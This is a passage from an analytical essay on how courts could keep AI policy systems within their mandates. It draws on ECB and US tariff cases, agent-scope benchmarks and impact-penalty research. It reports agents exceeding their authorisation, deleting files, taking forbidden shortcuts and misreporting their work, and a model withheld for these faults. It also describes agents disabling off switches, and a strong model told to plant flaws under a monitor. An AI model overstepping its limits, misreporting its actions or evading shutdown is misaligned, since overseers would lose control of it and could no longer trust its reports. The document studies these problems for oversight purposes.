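The exchange rate is of little use if the forecasts are wrong. In the PSPP case, the German judges could draw on experts at the oral hearing and on published reports by economists who doubted the purchases were working. These outsiders had less data than the ECB, but they understood the same models and could argue with the bank about them.

A system that forecast much better than any economist would weaken this check. If it predicted that a measure would leave rents unchanged, and the claimants' expert predicted a rise of 5 per cent, the court could not tell which forecast was wrong. The system's good record would give the court a reason to accept its forecast, and the court would end up deferring to the party it was supposed to review. If the system were no better than the economists, the court could use them as it does now, but the system's forecasts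 would be a weaker basis for weighing side effects.

The judges might want to consult an AI system themselves, but an argument that the Federal Constitutional Court made in 2020 counts against using a copy of the one under review. The court recalled that the EU Court itself, in a case about a Protestant welfare organisation, had said that review is pointless if the organisation under review settles any doubts about its own compliance. The German judges also rejected the idea that the ECB's risk management committee was better placed than a court to assess one of the programme's safeguards, because the committee was part of the ECB. A copy of the AI system would be even less independent than that committee, since it would probably repeat the original's errors exactly.

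A system from another developer would be a better choice. But if it had learned from much the same economic history, it might well share the first system's errors. Agreement between the two would then be weaker evidence than agreement between two people who had reached their views separately. The court would need to know how often both systems had been wrong in the same direction about past events.

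Comparing old forecasts with what happened is a more independent check. The system would have to record its forecasts before it acted and disclose them later. A single miss would prove little, since if the system predicted that 10,000 people would lose their jobs and 18,000 did, a rise in energy prices might explain the difference. But if the side effects were larger than forecast for 85 measures out of 100, a judge could reasonably suspect that the system understated them, unless the pattern was explained by a shock that affected many of the measures at once.

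The German judges wanted something similar from the ECB. After a government issued a bond, the central banks had to wait before buying it, so that investors would set the price first. The ECB kept the length of this wait secret. The judges accepted secrecy beforehand, but objected that no court could check whether the wait was long enough, or whether the central banks had observed it, unless the ECB disclosed its length afterwards.

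Checking afterwards is slow. The effect of low interest rates on pensions takes decades to appear, and a court cannot give people back the years in between. The checks could also distort the forecasts. If courts annulled measures with large predicted side effects, and the operator retrained the system to avoid defeats, the training might reward the system for predicting small side effects as much as for choosing harmless measures, even if nobody intended it.

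### Reasons that a court can demand and results that it can judge

The German judgment imposes a duty to give reasons and takes a first step toward having judges weigh results. The duty to give reasons would transfer more easily to an AI policy system, because a judge can check compliance from the record without putting a value on jobs or rents. The judge can check whether the system forecast its effects on subjects that the law leaves to others, whether it considered alternatives, and whether the legislature set the rates at which it traded one goal against another.

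The duty to give reasons would, however, lose one of its benefits when applied to an AI system. A committee that has to write a page about savers must first discuss them, and some members may change their minds. An AI system could write a thousand pages in support of any measure within minutes. If a court annulled the measure for lack of reasons, the system could add them and adopt it again the same afternoon. The complaint that better reasons turn an unlawful act into a lawful one would then apply to nearly every case. The reasons would restrain the system only if they also had to predict its decisions when an expert changed the facts, or if the bodies responsible for housing or pensions had time to read them and object before the measure took effect.

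To weigh results, judges need a forecast that does not come from the system and some view of how much harm is too much. In extreme cases, they could still see without a model that a measure is disproportionate, such as a tenfold fare rise that empties the buses and blocks the ring road for a small gain in revenue. The German rule that the duty to weigh grows with a programme's size and length would help with measures that look harmless individually, because the system would have to justify their combined effect as well as the latest step.

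Even in an extreme case, the judges could not be sure what their ruling would do. If they struck down the fare rise, the system might make up the revenue by cancelling night buses and reducing service to the suburbs, and people who had never heard of the case would lose service. A human authority might do the same, but it would take months and hold meetings that those people could attend. A court could reduce the problem by suspending the fare rise and requiring the system to publish its replacement plan before either took effect.

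## Limiting the means, and how well AI agents keep to their limits

A court can avoid both forecasting side effects and weighing them by using the permitted-means test, under which it checks only whether the mandate allows the means used. The transport authority could then raise bus fares even if this badly jammed the ring road, but it could not ban cars from the city centre even if the ban inconvenienced hardly anyone.

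This test keeps scope review from forbidding either nearly everything or nearly nothing, because the statute leaves out some useful instruments and a judge can read it without predicting traffic. To restrain an AI policy system the same way, a legislature would have to list the instruments the system may use, and the system would have to keep to the list.

### A power to regulate imports that did not include tariffs

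The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a US president respond to a foreign threat after declaring an emergency. It uses nine verbs, including "investigate", "regulate" and "prohibit", to describe what the president may do to imports and exports. In 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over illegal drugs and trade deficits, then imposed tariffs of 25 per cent on most goods from Canada and Mexico and at least 10 per cent on goods from all trading partners. At one point the total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 per cent. Several small businesses and twelve states sued.

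In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026, six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that the power to "regulate" imports, on which the government relied, did not include tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that a tariff is a tax, and that people do not ordinarily use "regulate" to mean "tax". The government could not name any American statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax, and it conceded that the Securities and Exchange Commission may regulate securities trading but not tax it.

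The majority also noted that none of the other eight verbs in the list lets a president raise revenue, and that most of them would be redundant if "regulate" were as broad as the government needed. The same phrase covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax. Congress normally names tariffs explicitly when it wants a president to impose them.

The government argued that a president who may prohibit imports must also be able to take the milder step of imposing tariffs. The majority replied that tariffs differ from the listed powers in kind, not degree. A president who meets the law's conditions could therefore ban all steel imports from a country but could not impose a 1 per cent tariff on them, although the ban would do much more harm to American builders. A judge applying the weighing test would probably favour the tariff over the ban.

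Roberts accepted that taxes can serve regulatory ends, but held that a power to regulate does not therefore include a power to tax. The president would still have lacked the power to impose the tariffs even if they had stopped every shipment of illegal drugs.

Justice Kavanaugh dissented, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026), he thought tariffs were an ordinary way to control imports. In 1975 an appeals court had read the same words in an earlier law as allowing some tariffs, and Congress reused them two years later. So even with a list of instruments, judges may disagree about what an entry covers. But they can use dictionaries, statutes and past cases to argue about what "regulate" means, without estimating how a tariff affects employment.

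### The major questions doctrine

Only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined the part of Roberts's opinion that relied on the major questions doctrine. Under this doctrine, the executive needs clear authorisation from Congress before it uses a power of extraordinary economic or political significance. The idea is that Congress would be unlikely to give away such an important decision in vague words. The Supreme Court had applied the doctrine in 2023 to a plan to cancel $430 billion of student debt under a power to "waive or modify" loan rules.

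Roberts thought the tariffs were a clear case. The government cited projections that the tariffs would cut the national deficit by $4 trillion. No president had used the 1977 law to impose a tariff in nearly half a century. Congress also usually limits the tariff powers it grants, and one statute, for example, allows a surcharge of at most 15 per cent for 150 days.

Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson agreed that the tariffs were unlawful but saw no need for the major questions doctrine. Kagan wrote that the ordinary tools of interpretation were enough, without a "major-questions thumb on the interpretive scales". The part of Roberts's opinion that relied on the doctrine got only three votes, so it is not binding precedent. The doctrine still stands because earlier majorities adopted it.

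The test otherwise ignores an act's effects, but under the doctrine, judges will demand clearer words before they accept that the mandate grants an instrument with large effects. Such an act can still be lawful. Suppose an AI policy system has the power to set "conditions of travel" and sells bus tickets only to people who let it track their phones all day. The words might barely cover this. A court that followed Roberts would ask whether the legislature had clearly meant to grant so much power, while one that followed Kagan would start from what "conditions of travel" normally means.

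The doctrine could matter more for an AI system than for a ministry, because an AI system could search thousands of old statutes for powers nobody had ever used. Judges applying the doctrine are especially suspicious of such powers.

### What the European Central Bank may and may not do

The ECB's statute, a protocol to the EU treaties, lists the bank's main instruments. The bank may take deposits from commercial banks, lend to them against adequate collateral, require them to hold minimum reserves, and buy and sell securities. The treaties ban it from lending to governments, including through overdrafts or by buying bonds directly from them. A government that could borrow freely from its central bank would have less reason to control its budget, and paying for public spending with newly created money can push up prices.

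A court can apply this ban without a forecast. If the ECB lent Spain €10 billion, the loan would be unlawful even if it steadied prices across the euro area. But the bank could have much the same effect on the Spanish treasury by buying Spanish bonds from investors just after Spain had issued them. In *Gauweiler* the EU Court therefore held that the ECB may not buy bonds from investors on terms that make the purchase equivalent in practice to buying from the government. This could happen if investors knew for certain that the ECB would buy the bonds from them. The judges therefore had to consider effects, but only by comparing the purchase with one forbidden act, not by adding up what it did to rents, pensions and jobs.

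The permitted-means test suits central banks because they have few instruments, and most of these are familiar transactions. A bond purchase, for example, has a seller, a price and a date. A central bank can't levy taxes or rewrite school curricula, so most of public policy stays outside its power however broadly it reads its objective.

But the test does not limit how much a bank may use an instrument. Every purchase under the PSPP was of a kind the statute allows, no matter how large the programme grew. A legislature can add caps on amount and duration to the list, as Congress does with tariffs, but a cap that looks generous in a normal year may be too low in a crisis.

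The ECB can also add to its list. Its Governing Council can adopt other methods of monetary control with two-thirds of the votes cast, although EU ministers must define the scope of any method that imposes obligations on outsiders. A similar clause for an AI policy system would make the test nearly useless, because the system could add to its own powers whenever it found a new instrument helpful.

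### A permission list for an AI

An AI policy system would act mostly through connections to other software, such as databases, payment systems and websites. Its mandate could list what it may do through each connection. For a system that runs a city's buses, the list might look like this.

| Instrument | What the system may do | What it may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Read ticket counts and bus positions | Read passengers' names, tax files or health records |
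| Payments | Pay for fuel and repairs, up to €50,000 at a time | Make loans or grants, or buy land |
| Contracts | Hire buses for up to one year | Hire staff or commit later budgets |
| Orders | Set departure times for its own drivers | Give orders to residents, shops or other public bodies |
| Publications | Publish timetables and forecasts of passenger numbers | Run political advertising or lobby councillors privately |

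A judge could apply most of these entries to a record of what the system did, without knowing why it did it. Broad entries would cause trouble, because an unqualified power to sign contracts covers almost anything money can buy. The list should therefore name the subject of each contract as well as the price.

Permissions should also expire. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent's limits in terms of data, tools, task scope and time. Legislatures can easily neglect time limits. Roberts pointed out that dozens of emergencies declared under the 1977 American law are still in force, the oldest from the Iranian hostage crisis more than four decades ago.

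Software can enforce much of an AI's permission list in advance, which is an advantage over the ECB's list. If the bus system tries to pay €60,000, the payment system can block the payment, whereas a court may take years to annul an unlawful contract. But software permissions rarely match an assignment exactly. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) distinguishes what a computer system will let an agent do from the work the agent has been given. Organisations usually set permissions by role, while assignments may change by the hour, so agents often have wider access than their current task requires. Where they do, the limit depends on the agent's own restraint or on a check afterwards.

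A longer list of permitted means also forbids less. The bus system needs only a handful of instruments, so many others that would be useful to it stay off limits. A system meant to raise living standards might need taxes, building permits, school budgets and medical contracts. Once the legislature had granted all of these, the permitted-means test would seldom stop the system from doing anything effective, which brings back the worry about a mandate that excludes nothing.

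### Whether advice and persuasion are instruments

The system could still change policy even if a legislature tried to avoid most of these problems by letting it only publish and advise, with no power to spend money or give orders. The ECB's OMT offer lowered borrowing costs by announcement alone, though only because investors believed the bank could and would carry it out.

Advice can also influence matters over which the adviser has no formal power. In August 2011 the ECB's president, Jean-Claude Trichet, and Mario Draghi, then head of Italy's central bank, wrote to the Italian prime minister. In their letter, which the newspaper *Corriere della Sera* later published, they asked for stricter pension rules, changes to wage bargaining and a balanced budget by 2013. A few days after the letter, the ECB started buying Italian bonds. Italy's parliament still had to pass any reform, so strictly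 speaking the ECB had used no instrument of pension policy. But the government needed the bond purchases and could hardly treat the letter as ordinary advice.

Courts differ in how they treat acts that bind nobody. Under the EU treaties, the EU Court cannot annul recommendations and opinions, because they are not binding. An AI system that gave only genuine advice might therefore escape that kind of review altogether. But when the World Health Organization asked the International Court of Justice for a legal opinion on nuclear weapons, the court required the question to fall within the organisation's activities, even though asking it bound nobody.

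An AI adviser might have more influence than a human one because it could write a different memo for each of a city's sixty councillors, answer every objection within seconds and keep doing so indefinitely. If the council adopted its proposals unchanged month after month, the adviser would in effect be an AI policy system, whatever its official title.

Still, a general ban on persuasion would be a mistake, because other public bodies need the system's forecasts to protect the areas they are responsible for. A forecast may also change their minds, and should if it is sound. A judge trying to separate good influence from bad would have to find out why each councillor voted as they did, which is harder than finding out why a central bank bought bonds.

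Limiting the form of the advice seems more practical than limiting its effect. The mandate could require the system to address only certain subjects, give everyone the same text and keep every message public. A judge could then check whether the system had lobbied a councillor privately, and would not have to decide how persuasive it had been. A public forecast might still change housing policy across the city, but that effect would not make the system fail the permitted-means test.

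### How well AI agents keep to an assigned scope

Nobody has tested whether an AI policy system would respect its mandate. But in 2026 several research groups tested whether AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks with many steps, keep to limits. Most of the tasks were ordinary office work, programming or computer security. The researchers set limits on each task, left the forbidden actions technically possible, and recorded how often the agents took one.

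Agents often stay within a limit if someone writes it down. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) tested four coding agents in 500 scenarios, over about 7,500 runs. In one scenario, a user asks for help tidying a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, but another holds the only copy of the passwords to a live system, and three of the four agents deleted it. The researchers also ran scenarios in two versions that differed only in whether the prompt spelled out what the user had agreed to. In these runs, Anthropic's Claude Code exceeded its scope 17.1 per cent of the time without that statement and never with it.

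The software around the model also mattered. OpenHands, which asks the user before it continues, overstepped in 0.2 to 4.5 per cent of runs, depending on the model it used. The other three products did so in 5.4 to 27.7 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1 per cent of runs in one product and 27.7 per cent in another. A government could therefore learn little about a policy system by testing the model alone. The absolute rates also depend on the choice of scenarios, since the researchers kept only those in which a reckless agent would do more damage than a cautious one.

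Written limits are less reliable when they block the agent's goal. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, September 2026) tested agents on 30 security tasks that they could not complete without breaking their instructions. In one, the agent had to look for a code in a company's helpdesk without changing any ticket, but it could reach the code only by changing one. The right response was to stop and report failure. The test covered eight models and 2,160 runs, a third of which had no limit, for comparison. In the runs with a limit, the agents broke it an estimated 13 to 66 per cent of the time.

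Those figures are an upper bound by design, because a real task usually has a permitted solution, which puts less pressure on the agent. They also depend partly on an AI judge that read the records and sometimes flagged innocent actions. Counting only the cases that needed no judge, where an agent handed in a code it could have obtained only by breaking the rules, the figures ranged from 4.4 to 32.2 per cent. Caldwell and colleagues call the study a pilot and its model results provisional.

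Public bodies face situations like this. When the ECB ran out of room to cut interest rates, it could buy bonds, an instrument listed in its statute. If the statute had offered no other instrument, the bank should have accepted missing its target. A mandate for an AI policy system should make clear that failure is acceptable in such a case, though that may not be enough, since the ScopeBench agents also had clear instructions.

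In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (October 2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues tested agents on tasks that could be finished without overstepping. They built 286 tasks in ten fields, including travel, finance and office work, from 44 documented cases. In one case, a user asked an agent to suggest which emails to delete, and the agent deleted some itself. They ran each task with four models at two levels of reasoning effort and in three software set-ups. The agents went beyond their authorisation in 19.2 per cent of the 6,864 runs, with rates for individual combinations ranging from 10.5 to 26.6 per cent.

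Agents overstepped their limits about as often at high reasoning effort (19.1 per cent of runs) as at low effort (19.3 per cent). Agents that asked the user a question before finishing overstepped in 14.0 per cent of runs, compared with 21.6 per cent for those that did not. This is only an association, and agents may ask more often in tasks where the limits are easy to see, but it is consistent with the low rates for OpenHands.

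The agents were about as likely to exceed their limits when doing so caused no direct harm as when it did. This matters for scope review because an act can be ultra vires even if it harms nobody. A safety test that counted only harmful acts would have missed more than a third of the violations.

Zhang and colleagues go too far in concluding that a user who hands over five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authority in one. They built the tasks around known failures and added pressures that might lead an agent to overstep. On these tasks, though, the true rate could be higher than 19.2 per cent, because the researchers counted only the forbidden actions they had defined in advance. The tasks also had a time limit of five minutes, and software played the user.

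The November study by Cao and colleagues produced much higher rates. It covered 13 models in 25,207 runs, and every task offered a permitted route and a tempting but forbidden shortcut. For example, an agent asked to draft an email with the details it already had might search a manager's mailbox for more. The models that completed at least nine tasks in ten took the shortcut in 43 to 61 per cent of runs.

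Cao and colleagues describe their test as a stress test, not an estimate of how agents behave in ordinary use. They kept a task only if at least two of eight trial runs crossed a limit, which raises the violation rates. Some limits came from professional norms that the agent had to infer. When people checked 20 of the tasks, they judged the permitted route workable in only 70 per cent. In the main experiment, though, at least one run succeeded without a violation in 86 per cent of the tasks analysed, so agents could usually have stayed within the limits.

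These studies give conflicting evidence on whether more capable models are worse at keeping to their limits. In the November results, the models that completed the most tasks also crossed the most limits, partly because weak models do too little to cross many. One weak model crossed a limit in only 3 per cent of runs but completed just 27 per cent of the tasks. In ScopeBench, however, Claude Opus 4.8 was more capable than Claude Sonnet 4.6 and much better at staying in scope, and Zhang and colleagues found no correlation between completing tasks and overstepping. More capable models have more opportunities to overstep, but capability doesn't seem to determine whether they do.

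Newer models may also behave better. Kanchi tested agents that competed for shared computing resources. In one scenario, older models interfered with another agent's resources nine times out of ten, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 never did so in 100 runs. The study also found that blocking violations of an agent's assigned scope did not remove all harm to others.

### A model that OpenAI held back

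At least one developer has withheld a model partly because it did not keep to its scope. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. It also misreported what it had done in some tests and was more deceptive overall than its predecessor.

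OpenAI also had a commercial reason to want some of the underlying behaviour. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up early. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to balance staying in scope against pushing through obstacles. Developers of a policy system would face the same difficulty. Missing data and a statutory limit can both keep the system from meeting its inflation target, and developers have to train it to work around the first but stop at the second.

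OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to GPT-6.1, on 17 November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents it as a model for users' hardest projects. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had paused training its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting the models off from the internet. Bloomberg does not report how well the new model stays in scope compared with GPT-6.1.

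OpenAI's decision suggests that developers can detect such problems before release and will sometimes delay it because of them. A court could not rely on that, because the company chose both the test and the pass mark. Given the false reports, a judge applying the permitted-means test should also get the record of what the system did from the payment system or the database, not from the AI's own summary.

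### From office tasks to public policy

The tests are good evidence that current agents can break a plain limit without malice or an attacker, sometimes in tasks they could have completed within the limit. They also support writing down an AI policy system's permissions and making the system ask before it does something doubtful.

These experiments cannot show how often an AI policy system would exceed its mandate. The researchers deliberately left forbidden actions open, while a government would presumably block as many as it could. But the agents worked for minutes, and a policy system would work for years on an objective it might never fully reach. Even a low rate of violations could be serious on that scale. A system that changed ten thousand departure times a month and broke its rules in one case out of a thousand would commit ten unlawful acts a month, most of them too small for anyone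 to take to court.

The limits in these tests were also clearer than legal limits often are, because the researchers had decided in advance which actions were forbidden. In *Learning Resources*, nine justices could not agree whether a president had the power he had used, even with months to think and hundreds of pages of argument. A policy system would need to recognise that kind of doubt and refer the question to someone with the authority to answer it. Courts are too slow and usually wait for a dispute, so the legislature would have to name an office that could reply within hours.

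The tests measured whether agents used forbidden means, but not how much agents changed their surroundings by permitted means. An AI running a bus system could score perfectly and still transform a district by changing the timetable. AI researchers have proposed impact penalties to limit such changes directly.

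## Limiting total impact through penalties for side effects

A developer who wanted a bus system to leave the rest of a city alone could not list every effect it must avoid, such as higher rents along a new line. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, connect this to the frame problem, the old difficulty in AI research that each action has many effects and nobody can write down all the bad ones. They would rather have designers state only what the system should do and rely on a general rule for what it should avoid.

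An impact penalty is a rule of this kind, since it applies even to changes that nobody thought of in advance. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so leaving things alone is a rough substitute for knowing what they want. The penalty also covers changes on subjects within the mandate. Because it limits only the size of changes, a system that kept to it could still act ultra vires in small ways.

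### Task reward minus a penalty

The basic formula subtracts the penalty from the reward for the task. In the version that Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use, the system receives this score at every step:

score = task reward − λ × d(actual state, baseline state)

The baseline is the state of the world that the designer compares with the actual one. The measure, d, is a number for how much the two differ, and the weight, λ, sets the penalty for each unit of difference.

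Krakovna and colleagues describe one agent whose shortest path across a room runs through a vase and another that has to break eggs to make an omelette. A strict ban on irreversible actions would protect the vase but rule out the omelette. With a suitable weight, the penalty for breaking the vase exceeds the value of the few seconds saved, while the penalty for breaking the eggs is smaller than the reward for the omelette.

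Researchers have tried three baselines. Suppose the bus system starts work in January, opens a new line in March and considers a fare rise in June. It compares the city after the fare rise with a baseline. The starting-state baseline is the city in January. The inaction baseline is the city as it would be in June if the system had done nothing all year. The stepwise inaction baseline is the city as it would be in June with the new line running and the old fares still in place.

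### Measuring a change by the options it removes

A designer could simply count everything that differs from the baseline. A box in the middle of a room would then count as much as a box wedged in a corner for good. Krakovna and colleagues instead measure how many possible states of the world become harder to reach. The reachability of a state is 1 if the world is already in it, 0 if the system can never bring it about, and otherwise a number that falls with each step of the way. At a discount of 0.99 per step, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90. Relative reachability is the average loss over all N possible states s:

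d = (1/N) × Σ max(R(baseline, s) − R(actual, s), 0)

R(baseline, s) is the reachability of state s from the baseline state, and R(actual, s) is its reachability from the actual state. The "max" sets gains in reachability to zero, so only losses count. If an action permanently puts 40 of 100 nearby states out of reach, d is about 0.4, and if it rules out only two, d is about 0.02. The exact calculation compares every pair of states, which is feasible only in very small simulations.

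Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced in *Conservative Agency*, uses goals in place of states. The designer gives the system some auxiliary goals, which serve only as a gauge. For each goal, the system estimates how well it could do if it devoted itself to that goal from then on. The penalty depends on how much its action changes those estimates. In the form that appears in the 2020 paper, with n auxiliary goals:

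penalty = λ × (1/n) × Σ |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(nothing)|

Qᵢ(action) is the best score the system could still achieve on goal i after taking the action, and Qᵢ(nothing) is the best it could achieve after doing nothing for one step.

Suppose the bus system has two auxiliary goals. They are worth 10 and 6 if it does nothing, and 8 and 7 if it opens a new line. The first value changes by 2 and the second by 1, so the average change is 1.5. Multiplying that by a weight of 2 gives a penalty of 3. If the line is worth 5 to the task, opening it scores 5 − 3 = 2 and doing nothing scores 0, so the system opens it. If the line is worth only 2, opening it scores −1, so the system does nothing.

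The change added to the penalty even though it made the second goal easier to achieve. Turner and colleagues penalize gains as well as losses to discourage a system from disabling its off switch. A system that expects its operators to switch it off could keep all its options by disabling the switch. Compared with being off, that would greatly increase its ability to achieve nearly every goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it.

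The auxiliary goals can even be random. An action that ruins one goal tends to ruin many others, as spilled paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor. One of those may be the goal that the designers had in mind but failed to write down. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) describes the problem as a game in which the system works towards an imperfect goal until, at some unknown time, a person reveals the true one. The paper proves that the best strategy trades off expected reward now against the ability to pursue a range of goals later. A legislature that amends a mandate after a few years is in much the same position as that person, and would want the system to still be able to pursue the amended goals.

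### Results in small simulated worlds

The first tests used gridworlds, simple simulations in which an agent moves from square to square. In 2019, Turner and colleagues used five of them, each with one kind of bad behaviour to avoid, such as pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person or disabling the off switch. An agent without a penalty failed three of the five. The full version of attainable utility preservation, which used a stepwise baseline and looked some way ahead, passed all five, while an earlier version of relative reachability passed three. Five random auxiliary goals were enough to keep the agent from pushing the crate into the corner.

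The weight, λ, had a strict upper limit, though. The 2019 version divides the total change in the auxiliary goals by their total value under inaction, so an action that reduces all their values to zero has a penalty of λ. Reaching the goal square ended the simulation and left every auxiliary goal worth nothing, so it incurred this full penalty. The task was worth 1, so finishing it scored 1 − λ. That score is negative when λ is above 1, and at those weights the agent never finished.

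In 2020 Turner and colleagues moved on to SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which coloured cells live, die and spread by themselves. The agent earned points for tasks such as creating grey cells in marked areas. Disturbing green cells did not affect its points, but the researchers scored that damage separately. Across four tasks, a penalty based on a single auxiliary goal cut the damage to between 28 and about 75 per cent of what an agent without the penalty caused. In the one task where new cells kept appearing at random, the agent with the penalty did 39 per cent as much damage as the agent without it and earned 11 per cent more reward. In another task it earned less.

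Surprisingly, the penalty raised the reward. The researchers suspect that it helped the agent learn, in which case the gain might disappear for a system that already does its task well. They were also surprised that four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one, the opposite of what they had seen in the gridworlds. Side effects tended to increase when the agent trained in more environments. When the researchers raised the penalty's weight far enough, the agent stopped moving.

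Current agents still cause the kind of side effects that these penalties are meant to prevent. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term "harmful success" for cases where a coding agent does what the user wanted but also causes harm, for example by deleting unrelated files. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) counts any change the user did not authorise as damage. Its designers therefore have to specify what is authorised for every task, which impact penalties were supposed to make unnecessary.

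### Penalties that make behaviour worse

A badly designed penalty can be worse than none. Krakovna and colleagues showed this in a gridworld where a belt carries a sushi dish towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the dish, nothing can restore the starting state. The agent only has to reach a goal square, and can do so without touching the dish. Agents penalized for departures from the starting state, measured by either relative reachability or attainable utility, took the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it, while an agent with no penalty usually left it alone.

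This fault would be serious in a policy system because other public bodies change things all the time. If the planning department approved flats on the site of some old workshops, a bus system with a January baseline could lower its penalty by making the site so hard to reach that the developers gave up. The penalty would then give the system a reason to interfere in land use, which it was meant to prevent.

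An inaction baseline removes that reason, since the flats would have gone up without the system. But it can lead a system to undo its own work. In another gridworld, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. The vase breaks in the baseline, so it counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. Several versions of the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. A bus system that earned credit for connecting an isolated village might cut the line once it had the credit, because every villager with a new job in town would add to the penalty.

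With a stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for each action once, when it acts, and gains nothing by reversing it. This baseline avoided both faults in the tests. Lindner and colleagues object that some reversals are useful. For example, an agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close it, or the wind may knock over a vase in the hall. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent has already been penalized for the broken vase by the time it is outside, so it has no reason to close the door.

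Some measures also ignore the size of the damage. If the penalty depends only on whether the system can return to the baseline, any irreversible action receives the maximum, and breaking a hundred vases brings no larger a penalty than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues tested this with a box that an agent had to push out of its way. Under such a penalty, the agent took the shorter path and wedged the box in a corner, whichever baseline they chose. It took the longer path under both relative reachability and attainable utility. A bus system with the reversibility penalty could ruin one workshop and then ruin the rest without any further penalty.

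Both inaction baselines assume that doing nothing is safe. It usually is for a cleaning robot, but a car that does nothing on a motorway will crash. A central bank can also do harm by leaving its interest rate alone while inflation climbs. Lindner and colleagues consider it an open problem to design a safe baseline for tasks that need constant control.

### A weight that changes during use

Designers often set the penalty's weight by starting high, where the system does nothing, and lowering it until the system does its job. Lindner and colleagues warn that a single reduction may take the system straight from inaction to unsafe behaviour, because the range of useful weights can be very narrow. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, propose adjusting the weight while the system is running.

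In their method, published in May 2026, a strong AI model proposes several actions and scores their usefulness. Weaker models, or any other checks that produce a number, score the same actions and also a cautious baseline action, such as deferring to a person. The penalty for an action is the total difference between its scores from these overseers and the baseline's. The method picks the action with the highest usefulness after subtracting the weighted penalty, then changes the weight according to what happened:

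new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

The loss is 1 if the action caused a violation and 0 otherwise, α is the violation rate that the operator will accept, and η sets the size of each adjustment. If α is 5 per cent and η is 0.1, a violation raises the weight by 0.095 and a decision without one lowers it by 0.005. Nineteen decisions without a violation therefore offset one violation, which holds the violation rate near 5 per cent.

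This avoids a difficulty with older penalties, which work only if training makes the system care about them. Here the selection happens outside the strong model, which need not share the aim of keeping impact low. Overman and Bayati also prove a limit on the average loss over the first T decisions. It is at most

α + ((λ* − λ₀)/η + 1) / T

where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ* is a weight at which the system always chooses the baseline action. If λ₀ is 0, λ* is 1 and η is 0.1, the second term is 11 percentage points after 100 decisions and about a tenth of a point after 10,000. A system that changes ten thousand departure times a month would get that far in a month. A system that set an interest rate eight times a year would need more than twelve years for its first hundred decisions.

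The method kept close to its targets in two experiments, but how much it reduced performance varied. The first experiment used 300 programming tasks, and the researchers had secretly told the strong agent to plant flaws in about half of its most thorough solutions. Without a penalty, the system accepted a flawed solution in 55 per cent of tasks and produced working code in 29 per cent. With a target of 5 per cent, it accepted flawed solutions in 5.0 per cent of tasks, but working code fell to 14.3 per cent, little better than the 12 per cent from always taking the cautious option. The second experiment used a text adventure with moral choices. A target of 15 per cent reduced violations from 21.5 to 12.7 per cent without reducing the reward, while a target of 5 per cent reduced violations to 6.2 per cent and cut the reward by about a quarter.

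The proof requires that the baseline action never causes a violation, that the overseers score every other action at least slightly differently from it, and that someone observes the loss. Losses may arrive late, but a delay of D decisions adds D/T to the bound. If the system decides at a steady pace, D/T is the delay divided by the time the system has been running. If the harm from a measure takes a year to appear, the bound is still 10 percentage points looser after ten years, although the actual rate may be lower.

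Overman and Bayati add that controlling a long-run rate is a poor defence against very rare catastrophes. It also fits awkwardly with legal limits, since a court would not excuse an ultra vires act because the authority's previous nineteen were lawful. The method would be better suited to harms that the law tolerates in small numbers, such as late buses, than to breaches of the mandate.

### The same choices in court

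A judge who weighs side effects also needs a baseline, a measure and a weight, though judgments rarely set them out. When the German Constitutional Court objected in 2020 that the ECB had not weighed the effects of its bond purchases on savers and house prices, it was implicitly comparing those effects with some other state of the world. Savers were earning less than in early 2015, but some of them might have been worse off if the ECB had bought nothing, because they might have lost their jobs in a slump. The choice of baseline can decide the case, and only the comparison with early 2015 uses facts that anyone can look up.

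Courts that review one act at a time are close to using a stepwise baseline. The German judges feared that a series of defensible steps could add up to a new power, which is hard to see when each step is measured from the result of the last. An impact penalty should handle small steps better than a court that disregards trivial effects, because it penalizes every step and the penalties add up. But the simplest version penalizes delayed effects too lightly, as Turner and colleagues found when an agent disabled its off switch one step before a shutdown.

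Choosing the measure also means choosing whose options matter. Turner and colleagues suggest replacing some random auxiliary goals with relevant ones, which a legislature could take from the mandates of other bodies, such as the number of new homes or the number of pupils who live near a school. But *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) points out that relative reachability and attainable utility both measure what the agent can do, not what people can do. A court protecting a planning department's mandate would care about the department's ability to get homes built. If a bus system gradually took over the department's work, that ability would disappear, while the bus system's own ability to get homes built might hardly change.

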